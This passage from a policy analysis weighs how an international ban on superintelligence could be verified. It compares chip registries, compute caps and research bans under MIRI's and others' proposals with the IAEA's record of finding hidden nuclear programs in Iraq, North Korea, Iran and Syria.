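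This method is good at finding sites whose owners aren't hiding them. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. A 100-megawatt site can hold nearly 80,000 H100s, so public mapping becomes patchy well above the size that satellites can detect, because a satellite must first be pointed at the right place.

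The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on public lists of data centers, which vary in accuracy. Much of this work has covered the United States, where companies file public permits and local newspapers report on building projects. An analyst searching a closed country would have less information to start from.

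### MIRI's timetable and its own deadline

MIRI's researchers would start with the largest clusters because they are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a registration deadline for each size range. Each deadline closely matches the time the smallest cluster in that range would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. For example, authorities would have 10 days to register clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and a cluster of exactly 1,000 would need 12 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

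The larger clusters in each group could finish a forbidden run much faster. The table gives the number of these runs that a cluster near the top of each group could finish before its registration date.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Registration date | Time for one run of 10²⁴ FLOP at the top of the group | Runs possible by that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours, for 100,000 chips | 8 |
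| 1,000 to 10,000 | Day 10 | 1.2 days | 8 |
| 100 to 1,000 | Day 100 | 12 days | 8 |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 | 117 days | 6 |

The runs would be illegal from the first day, and MIRI's researchers expect governments to be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement begins. Inspectors would also go to the biggest data centers on the first day, while aircraft watched for anyone taking chips away. So the risk in the top two groups is lower than the table suggests. It is higher in the bottom two, where authorities would often not know where to send inspectors.

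The dates also conflict with the 120-day deadline in the draft's Article V, because the appendix allows about 610 more days for clusters of 16 to 100. If both were in force, nearly every government would be violating Article V from day 121, even if it was trying to comply.

The two can be partly reconciled. Owners would have to report their clusters to their own government on the first day, and the appendix says all covered clusters should have been reported by day 100. The remaining time could then be for finding owners who had failed to report. But Article V makes the government responsible for locating all clusters, including unreported ones.

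A deadline that everybody misses is worse than a later one, because inspectors can't tell a government that is still looking for clusters from one that is hiding them. They had this problem when they found an unregistered cluster of 90 chips on day 300. A country that wanted to cheat could blame every discovery on the difficulty of the search. Negotiators could fix this by writing the later dates into Article V and requiring owners to keep unregistered clusters switched off. Owners of innocent clusters would have a reason to report them, and any unregistered cluster found running would be clear evidence of a violation.

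MIRI's notes on Article V mention another schedule, which would give governments 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and 30 more for those above 10,000. That would be easier for the authorities, but a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish about 34 forbidden runs in 40 days. MIRI's researchers concede that a staged approach gives governments more opportunity to hide chips. They point to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground tests because they were hard to detect.

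### How much compute is in small clusters

MIRI's researchers are comfortable starting the search with the largest clusters because they believe most chips are in a few large sites. For their chart of the search, they assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which they fitted to a 2025 dataset. In a Pareto distribution, the number of clusters above a given size grows by the same factor every time the size drops tenfold. If there are 500 clusters above 10,000 chips and the factor is five, there are 2,500 above 1,000 and 12,500 above 100.

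The amount of compute in small clusters depends heavily on this factor. The 2023 estimates for data centers of all kinds suggest that the number of sites grows 8 to 90 times when the size falls a hundredfold, or about 3 to 9 times for each tenfold drop. The next table shows how much compute would be in small clusters for three factors in that range, if clusters ran from 16 to a million H100-equivalents.

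| Growth in the number of clusters for each tenfold drop in size | Compute in clusters below 10,000 | Below 1,000 | Below 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| About 5 | 22% | 9% | 3% |
| About 8 | 45% | 25% | 10% |

Authorities who registered every cluster above 100 chips would find more than 99 percent of the compute with the lowest factor and 90 percent with the highest. AI clusters are probably more concentrated than data centers in general, so the top row may be closest to the truth. Even in that row, clusters below 1,000 chips would hold twice the 1.5 percent of compute that Plan A allows for.

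With the middle factor and a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, there would be about 540 clusters with more than 10,000 chips, 2,200 with 1,000 to 10,000, 11,000 with 100 to 1,000, and 37,000 with 16 to 100. Inspectors could visit the 540 largest fairly quickly. The 37,000 smallest would together hold only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, but finding them would take most of the effort.

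There are two reasons to be careful with MIRI's assumption that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution. A dataset of known clusters is likely to be most complete for the largest ones, so a curve fitted to it could underestimate the number of small ones. More importantly, the distribution describes clusters that companies and universities had no reason to hide, whereas a government planning to cheat would choose a size that helped its cluster escape detection. The Pareto curve is useful for estimating how many ordinary owners might be slow to register, but not how large a deliberately hidden site would be.

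### How soon somebody would notice

A secret cluster needs people to build and run it, and any of them might talk. Suppose each person has a 0.5 percent chance every year of telling a foreign government. If 200 people know about the site, the chance that at least one of them reports it is about 8 percent in the first month and 63 percent in the first year. If only ten people know, the chance is about 5 percent in the first year. The 0.5 percent is invented, and a government would try to pick loyal staff, but whistleblowers are a better defense against large, long projects than against small, quick ones because more people have more time to report them.

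The value of a tip also depends on the plan. The 28,000 hidden chips in the Chinese example would break MIRI's cap in 10 hours, long before anyone was likely to report them. They would need 14 months to reach Aguirre's cap, and in the 200-person example there would be about a two in three chance of a report by then. A later discovery could still matter under MIRI's plan, because breaking the cap wouldn't immediately produce a superintelligence, but nobody knows how late would be too late.

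Plan A relies on a secret project taking more than a decade to become a serious threat, and predicts that someone would very likely detect it in that time. In the scenario branch that includes such a project, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If each of 200 people had an independent 0.5 percent chance per year of reporting it, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one report within ten years would be over 99.9 percent.

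By 2040 in the scenario, both governments are very confident that no secret project exists. Most of that confidence comes from technology the forecasters expect by then, including reliable lie detectors and ways to verify what AI systems are doing without exposing private data. They are less sure that ordinary detection would be enough.

Intelligence agencies could find undeclared clusters more easily by starting to look before there is an agreement. MIRI's researchers want governments to collect information now about where other countries' chips are, and to share the locations of large data centers voluntarily. A government that had watched a rival for two years could check the rival's first register against its own list of sites, and any site missing from the register would immediately be grounds for suspicion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies,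 leaks and interviews as highly feasible within a year, so most of this work could start without new technology.

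## How nuclear inspectors missed and found undeclared sites

Nobody has yet searched for secret AI clusters under a treaty. The closest precedent is the IAEA, whose inspectors have spent decades checking that governments aren't hiding nuclear work. Aguirre's proposed agency and much of MIRI's draft copy its methods.

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share to around 90 percent for a weapon. Plutonium forms in the fuel of a running reactor, and a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked that the declared material was still there.

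### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. It declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. Inspectors went there twice a year. Thorne (1992) recalled in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the declared areas made up little more than a quarter of the site.

Iraq began secret enrichment work at Tuwaitha itself in 1982, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. The work used calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes by bending a stream of charged atoms with strong magnets so that the lighter isotope follows a tighter curve. The Washington Institute, a think tank, estimates that the secret program involved about 20,000 people and cost $10 to $15 billion. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, says the program went undetected for a decade because of loopholes in the inspection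 rules.

Those numbers are discouraging for anyone who relies on whistleblowers. If each of the 20,000 workers had a 0.5 percent chance a year of telling a foreign government, as in the earlier example, they would have made about 100 reports a year. Most of the workers probably didn't know what they were working on. Some reports may have reached foreign intelligence services, but the IAEA had only press speculation.

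Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its nuclear work and admit inspectors to suspected sites as well as known ones. Iraq at first denied having any material usable in weapons. In May, inspectors found bombed buildings that had been stripped of equipment and then wrecked further. At Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made transformers, they noticed a supply of far more electricity than a transformer factory would need. Veterans of the American wartime bomb project who had worked with calutrons then studied the team's photographs.

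Reconnaissance pictures showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be calutron magnets. Guards at one military camp kept inspectors out for three days, and by then the discs were gone. The team arrived at the next camp without warning. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a rear exit. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred loaded vehicles. Three days was enough to move magnets too thick for Iraq to blow up, so it would be more than enough to move a few truckloads of servers.

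In July 1991 Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium, some of it a by-product of fertilizer production. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it had also begun a crash program to make a bomb from declared reactor fuel that inspectors were counting, but the Gulf War interrupted the program.

### North Korea's first declaration

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't accept full inspections until April 1992, nearly five years late. Its first declaration, a month later, listed a reprocessing plant as a "radiochemical laboratory". North Korea also showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium and said this was all it had ever extracted, in a single operation in 1990.

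The IAEA's laboratories could test that claim. Some of the plutonium in any batch slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the batch was extracted. The samples pointed to several extractions, and the waste didn't match the plutonium. The IAEA said the analysis couldn't show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures that looked like nuclear waste stores. According to Fischer's *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (1997), North Korea had planted trees and used other camouflage to disguise them. North Korea said the buildings were military and refused entry. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, the first time it had tried to use its right to inspect an undeclared location, and its board backed the demand within four days.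 North Korea could not veto the inspection, but about two weeks later it announced that it would leave the treaty.

The Security Council responded by inviting North Korea to comply. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct how it had used the fuel. A deal with the United States that October froze the program in return for oil and two power reactors. It also postponed inspection of the waste stores by at least five years. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

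Inspectors found inconsistencies in North Korea's false declaration within months, which is encouraging for a chip registry. But they never got to use what they had learned, because nobody was willing to force North Korea to give them access.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's members responded to Iraq with the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997. Countries sign it in addition to their existing inspection agreements. It requires governments to report much more than nuclear material, including uranium mines, research on enrichment and reprocessing, and the manufacture and export of key equipment such as centrifuge parts.

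It also lets inspectors into any building on a declared site, usually at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. In Iraq, this would have given them access to the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha. Away from declared sites, they can ask to take samples of dust, soil or water wherever they have questions. But a government that says it can't give access may offer a nearby location or other evidence instead, so inspectors still don't have a right to search anywhere.

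The Additional Protocol's main weakness is that joining is optional. More than 140 countries have it in force, but North Korea and Assad's Syria never accepted it, and Iran applied it only for a few years at a time. Inspectors have therefore had the wider powers mostly in countries that gave little cause for suspicion. MIRI's draft handles this better, because a country couldn't join without accepting the tracking of chip production and the inspection rules.

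### Iran's Natanz and Fordow sites

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran had declared its research reactors and the power station it was building at Bushehr, but not the Natanz plant. Inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003, and later that year Iran acknowledged that it had worked on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, for 18 years.

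Iran's agreement at the time required it to provide the plant's design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so it could legally build most of the plant in secret. A chip registry would have the same gap if owners had to register clusters only when they switched them on. MIRI's draft would avoid this by tracking new chips from the factory.

Iran had also tested centrifuges at a workshop in Tehran. It delayed inspectors' sampling there for months and refitted the building, but their swabs still picked up particles of enriched uranium.

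In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, Fordow. Days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had known about it for years. Iran had built the plant inside a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. That was too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year. Inspectors then monitored both plants until Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025.

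Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent before the attacks, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (Murphy, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*, 2026). How much of it remains is unclear. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. Seventeen months later, the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

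The International Atomic Energy Agency had counted Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, but the count became useless once inspectors lost access. A chip registry could fail as quickly. The chips' owners could then keep using them without modifying them, whereas Iran would have to enrich its uranium further to make a bomb.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the desert of eastern Syria. American intelligence later concluded that it was an unfinished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to producing plutonium. Syria had not declared the site, and after the bombing it cleared the rubble and denied that the building was a reactor. Inspectors visited once, in 2008, and found traces of uranium. Syria then obstructed the investigation for years. The IAEA's board found Syria in violation in 2011, with little effect.

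Inspectors got answers only after Bashar al-Assad fell from power in 2024. The new government gave them free access, and in July 2026 it told the IAEA about a hidden store of nuclear material. ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it. They found about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods. That September the agency confirmed that the building bombed 19 years earlier had been a reactor.

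Excavators have also uncovered cooling infrastructure at the bombed site, and inspectors confirmed in August 2026 that it was consistent with a nuclear reactor's, ABC News reported. Analysts rely heavily on cooling equipment to find data centers, and Syria's case suggests that a government can bury some of it.

### Who found the hidden sites

Governments' intelligence services, an exile group and a war revealed most of these undeclared sites. Routine inspections of declared sites revealed none of them, although in North Korea they showed that plutonium was missing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of lessons for AI treaties, found that the older system, designed around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. It found no known major failures in the stronger systems that followed, but those systems had faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating.

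It adds that the undeclared programs were all discovered or abandoned before they produced weapons. North Korea built its bombs after leaving the treaty. This is reassuring, though a program that nobody discovered wouldn't appear in the record. South Africa built seven nuclear devices while it was not under full inspections, secretly dismantled them by 1991, and voluntarily declared them only in 1993 (SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, 2023).

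The intelligence that exposed these programs also came from stronger countries watching weaker ones. Under a superintelligence ban, the United States and China would mainly have to watch each other, and each is much better at keeping secrets than Iraq or Syria.

### Where chips are easier to control than uranium

The concentrated supply chain for AI chips is the best argument for the chip proposals. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it with the supply of nuclear equipment that the main supplier countries place under export controls. Each type of nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Iraq could extract uranium while making fertilizer, but no other industry produces advanced chips as a by-product. Belfield would give countries access to the best chips only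 if they accepted inspections, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does with nuclear technology. He concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to train across scattered sites or with far less compute.

Electricity also favors the chip proposals, but only for large clusters. A modern centrifuge plant uses about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, and one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units:

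5,000 units × 50 kilowatt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 30 kilowatts

A plant that made one bomb a year would therefore draw about as much power as 23 H100s. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws more than 300 times as much, so a government trying to break Aguirre's cap would be much more conspicuous than one enriching uranium. Under MIRI's cap, even 100 hidden chips would be a problem, and they would draw only about 130 kilowatts. Iraq's calutrons used far more power than centrifuges do, yet IAEA inspectors noticed Tarmiya's electricity supply only once they were inside the site.

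### Where chips are harder to control

Chips leave no traces like the particles that revealed the Tehran workshop. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) describes samples from 2024 that still contained processed uranium 17 years after the bombing. If an operator wiped a cluster's storage and removed the chips, a swab of the empty room would reveal nothing about the model trained there. The aging of North Korea's plutonium left a record of its past, but a chip's aging does not record what it has computed.

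Hidden chips are also ready to use. The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by estimating how long a government would need to turn each type of nuclear material into bomb parts. The table compares these estimates with the time hidden clusters would need to exceed the proposed training caps.

| What a government has hidden | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months to make bomb parts |
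| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months to make bomb parts |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days to make bomb parts |
| 100,000 H100s | 117 days to break Aguirre's cap |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days to break MIRI's cap |
| 28,000 H100s | 10 hours to break MIRI's cap |

By this measure, hidden chips are closer to bomb metal than to uranium ore. Iraq's program ran for a decade without producing a bomb, so even a late discovery came before Iraq had one. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the chip proposals, because finished bomb parts are most of a bomb, while a model trained with more compute than MIRI's cap allows is probably still far short of superintelligence. But the IAEA knows how much uranium a bomb takes, and there is no comparable figure for the compute a superintelligence takes.

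Ordinary businesses also own large numbers of chips, which isn't true of plutonium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no input that governments can withhold as easily as plutonium or enriched uranium, and that computing power is only the closest equivalent. Afina and Lewis (2023), two security specialists, say in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the comparison distorts the debate about regulation. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls the two technologies more different than alike, but points out that both require finite physical inputs.

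### What arms control specialists would copy

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), an arms control research center at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of 99 verified agreements. An analysis based on it concludes that an AI treaty will need a hybrid of existing systems, including the mutual inspections of missile plants by the United States and the Soviet Union. The number of sites seems manageable, given the IAEA's workload. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, over twice the 540 or so clusters above 10,000 chips in the earlier estimate. An agency of that size could not inspect the tens of thousands of smaller clusters unless governments first merged them.

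In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage expects inspections to answer some questions better than others. Inspectors can see large-scale enrichment much more easily than they can establish whether a government has decided to build a bomb, and in 2025 the American and Israeli governments seemed to disagree about whether Iran had. He thinks AI will probably raise similar problems. Checking that 50,000 chips are in a building is like checking centrifuges, while judging whether a permitted experiment is a step toward superintelligence is more like judging a government's intentions.

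In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) cites the early 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests as a warning. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, but according to Daley, neither number came from a technical expert. MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year could become a similar bargaining figure. Analysts could instead base a limit on how many suspicious buildings they expect to find and how many of those they could rule out using electricity records, but no government has published such an estimate for chips.

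## When counting chips stops limiting capability

A registry counts hardware, which is only one of the things that make an AI model capable. Even if inspectors found every chip and every operator obeyed the training caps, AI could keep improving. Researchers would learn to get more out of the same compute, and volunteers could pool computers too small to register. Companies could use existing models for AI research, and anyone could build on already published models.

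### Better methods under a fixed cap

MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP limits the compute in a training run, but the same compute produces a more capable model each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies on an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

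The 16-chip threshold becomes outdated at the same rate as the cap. MIRI chose it because 16 H100s need two years to reach the cap. If the technical body lowered the cap 27-fold to keep pace with better methods, the threshold would have to fall to 0.6 of a chip to keep that two-year delay, and even a single H100 would have to be declared. MIRI's researchers accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous at this pace. They doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and they think it would be wrong to try.

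Newer estimates of the pace of efficiency gains disagree widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared older models with newer ones that matched them using less compute. It found yearly savings of twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but warns that the method is quite unreliable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) averaged four earlier estimates, one of them only about 9 percent a year, and got about 2.5-fold.

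| Yearly gain from better methods | What 10²⁴ FLOP would be worth after three years | Where the 16-chip line would have to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 chips |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1 chip |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.07 |
| 10-fold | 10²⁷ | 0.02 |

In the bottom row, MIRI's cap would allow as much in three years as Aguirre's cap does now.

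The 9 percent figure comes from experiments in which researchers retrained older designs with and without each innovation. Most of the total gain came from a few changes that help much more in large runs than in small ones, and Tadepalli's 9 percent is what remains after he removes every gain that depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might have cut the compute needed only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from better methods over about the same period.

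This is somewhat reassuring for people who favor compute caps, because a cap would also prevent the large experiments in which the most valuable methods have paid off. But MIRI's cap is 100 million times larger than those small runs, and there is evidence of fast progress below it. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an open research project that used 10²³ FLOP to train a model with 129 billion parameters, only 16 billion of which were used for each piece of text. Compared with the project's previous recipe, this gave a 6.7-fold speedup in theory and a 3.6-fold speedup on the project's own chips. The larger figure is probably the relevant one, because MIRI's cap counts operations, not hours. The team also says that its small runs let it predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2 percent, so researchers who obeyed the cap could learn a good deal about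 building models above it.

Yearly averages also hide sudden jumps. By the estimate MIRI cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress in one step. In the retraining experiments, the switch to transformers accounted for 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. A technical body that reviewed its thresholds every year could handle steady threefold annual progress, but it might learn of a comparable advance only after somebody had used it.

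### Banning research

MIRI responds by proposing to ban some AI research as well. Article VIII of the draft restricts work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training methods designed to get around the caps or avoid the monitored buildings, and on making AI chips faster or easier to produce. The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, host, teach or publish. Work on a specific use, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

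The draft's reason is that capability grows with both compute and method, so a limit on one does not limit the other. MIRI's researchers call the ban controversial and say they are not excited about it.

Governments would verify the ban mostly by keeping track of people. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical. The United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and an official from the researcher's own country could watch. They would also track where those researchers worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Inspectors would also search for unapproved methods before each monitored training run.

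Governments have tried to control technical knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out alone. Until 1996, American arms-export rules held back the private use of strong encryption. In 1994, governments set up a center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. MIRI suggests paying AI researchers in a similar way.

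The precedent of nuclear secrecy is legally uncertain, though. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the secrecy rule violated free speech. Nuclear weapons research also needs materials that few people can get, while a new training method may need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. MIRI's researchers concede that such small projects would be hard to detect, especially ones exploring alternatives to current AI.

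The line between restricted and permitted work would also be hard to maintain. A drug company that found a way to train its chemistry model with less compute might have found a method that works for any model. Under the draft, the technical body would rule on such cases, but only if the company recognized that its method might apply more widely and reported it.

The ban would probably work best against open research, because most scientists want legal, paid jobs and publishable results. For that reason, MIRI suggests starting with funding and publication. Nobody knows how much this would slow the field. If it halved how fast savings double, a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.7-fold. After three years, the 16-chip threshold would have to fall to three chips instead of 0.6. Inspectors still couldn't enforce a threshold that low, but negotiators would have several more years before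 the rules had to cover individual chips.

### Training across many small sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* distinguishes distributed training, in which a company links its own data centers to train one model, from decentralized training, in which many owners contribute their computers and nobody is in charge. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that big companies want distributed training because a project that needs 10 gigawatts is easier to power as ten sites of 1 gigawatt. Sites that large would be on any registry. Decentralized training is harder for a registry to cover, because every computer in the network can be below the size that owners must declare.

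Decentralized training has grown quickly. An early project trained a 10-billion-parameter model using only approved participants. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model that anyone could help train over ordinary internet connections. The model was substantially larger than those from earlier runs of this kind, and it scored about as well as models of similar size that companies had trained in single clusters.

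*Agora* (2026) reports a smaller run that matters more for a registry because it used mostly consumer graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, joining and leaving as they liked, at 63 percent of the efficiency of a normal cluster. The reported speeds imply that the whole network had about as much computing power as 41 H100s, or an average of about an eighth of an H100 per contributor. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, based on the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training data. That is over MIRI's threshold for advance approval.

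Under MIRI's draft, the network would have been an illegal undeclared cluster, since its chips were working on the same job. A registry would not have revealed it, because no contributor owned enough hardware to be listed. If the efficiency held, about 1,400 such contributors could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year.

A project that recruits volunteers in public is easy to find, and an inspector could join it. A government that wanted secrecy would have to buy and house the machines itself. MIRI simulated this case before it added the memory limit to its definition of a cluster. The limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Tens of thousands of sites would need technicians, any of whom might talk, and an inspector who found one site could look for network traffic leading to the others. This argument is persuasive for a frontier-scale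 model, but a training run just above MIRI's cap would need far fewer sites and people.

Plan A's supporters worry much less about this, mostly because they draw the line elsewhere. They estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which is a good reason to think nobody could do it in secret. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander adds that the largest successful decentralized run had reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and used proper AI chips. But if he means a frontier run the size of Grok 4's, 0.1 percent is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half of MIRI's cap. By the same scaling, a run at MIRI's cap would need one or two of every 10,000 phones and computers in the world. That is still a lot of devices, but criminals and advertisers have reached large numbers of people's devices before, and an American or Chinese phone maker could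 enlist its phones with a software update.

### Running the models that already exist

Every plan with a training cap lets people run at least some existing models. MIRI allows this because it judged in August 2025 that running those models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence.

That judgment is now much harder to defend. Tadepalli writes that AI companies report faster research from using their own models, and that AI systems are already helping to build their successors. He also cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software and research tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. Since 2023 that length has doubled about every 131 days. If the trend continued, it grew about 13-fold between August 2025 and December 2026. In 2026, AI systems also solved mathematical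 problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and finding a better training method is partly a mathematical problem.

None of this proves that today's models could reach superintelligence by themselves. METR's tasks have clearer goals than real research and are scored automatically. But the draft depends on existing models being of little use for AI research, and the companies that own them say they are useful for it.

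Tadepalli models what would happen if the number of chips and human researchers stopped growing while AI kept helping with research. This is close to the situation that a perfect registry and a freeze on chip production would create. In his model, progress speeds up without limit only if AI takes over more kinds of research tasks fast enough and the compute it needs per task falls fast enough. Otherwise, the pace of research is limited by the tasks left to people or by the fixed number of AI researchers that the chips can run.

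He estimates that models are taking over tasks more than fast enough to meet the first condition. By his estimate, the second is only just met, since each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and the acceleration needs at least a factor of 2 to continue. When he varied all his inputs within the published ranges, 49 percent of the simulations ended in runaway progress. He warns against reading this as a probability because the data are too poor. The largest source of uncertainty, at 45 percent of the total, was the speed of efficiency gains, which is also the figure that matters most to MIRI's thresholds.

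The model counts the chips that run AI researchers but omits the chips those researchers would need for experiments and for training the next model. This matters for a ban because a training cap restricts those experiments and training runs. An AI system that thought of a better method would still have to train something to use it, and under MIRI's draft that run would need approval or have to stay small. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and a large data center could do thousands of them in a day if inspectors mistook them for ordinary work.

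The research ban would also be harder to enforce if AI agents did the research. Interviewing 5,000 people and tracking their jobs makes sense while people do the work. With AI agents, a few people with access to a declared data center could direct a large program, and there would be no other staff to interview or defect.

### What monitoring inference would require

To control AI agents that invent new training methods, inspectors would need to know what the models were doing as well as whether the chips were training. In 2026, MIRI presented work on detecting hidden training from measurements that chips already report, since high-end chips behave differently when they train a model. Such a check would miss the agents' research, because the chips would only be running models.

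Inspectors could require data centers to run only approved models, and confirm this by rerunning samples of the work. To learn what anyone had asked those models to do, a person or an automated system would have to read the requests and the answers.

AI companies already screen users' requests to some extent, for example to catch people who want help with biological weapons. MIRI's researchers say it is unclear how thorough that screening is, or whether it would stay reliable as models improved. AI research would be harder to recognize than weapons work, because a request to make a program use memory more efficiently could come from a bank or from a team speeding up a forbidden training run. Tadepalli mentions a study that sorted Anthropic's model development into 378 kinds of task, many of which presumably look like ordinary programming to an outsider.

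A workable system would probably use software to review the traffic and pass only suspicious cases to a person. One of MIRI's 2026 papers recommends this kind of automated review because it protects privacy. But the software would need access to business secrets and private conversations on a huge scale, and the American and Chinese governments would both want to know how it decided what was suspicious. A secret research team could also split its work into harmless-looking requests from many accounts. Detecting this would require connecting those requests, which takes more surveillance than reading each one alone.

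Limiting quantity is less invasive than judging content. Aguirre's plan is the only one of the four that limits quantity directly, by capping both the compute behind any single output and the speed of a running system. MIRI's draft would let the council cap chip production, which indirectly limits how many AI systems anyone could run as researchers. But the same chips can run more of these systems each year. Tadepalli cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions has been falling about 3.2-fold a year, not counting hardware improvements.

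### Models that anyone can download

Inspectors can read traffic only in buildings they can enter, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on hardware too small to require declaration. MIRI's main safeguard here is a limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of old models.

That limit would stop a company from using a large declared cluster to turn an old model into a much better one, and the cap on new training would stop developers from releasing many more large models. The cap would have affected the Marin project, which in August 2026 began training a 535-billion-parameter model in public, on 11 racks of Nvidia chips over about three months. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the total at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly three times MIRI's cap. But the team published its code, data recipe and failed experiments as it went, and an inspector who halted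 the run could not have taken those back.

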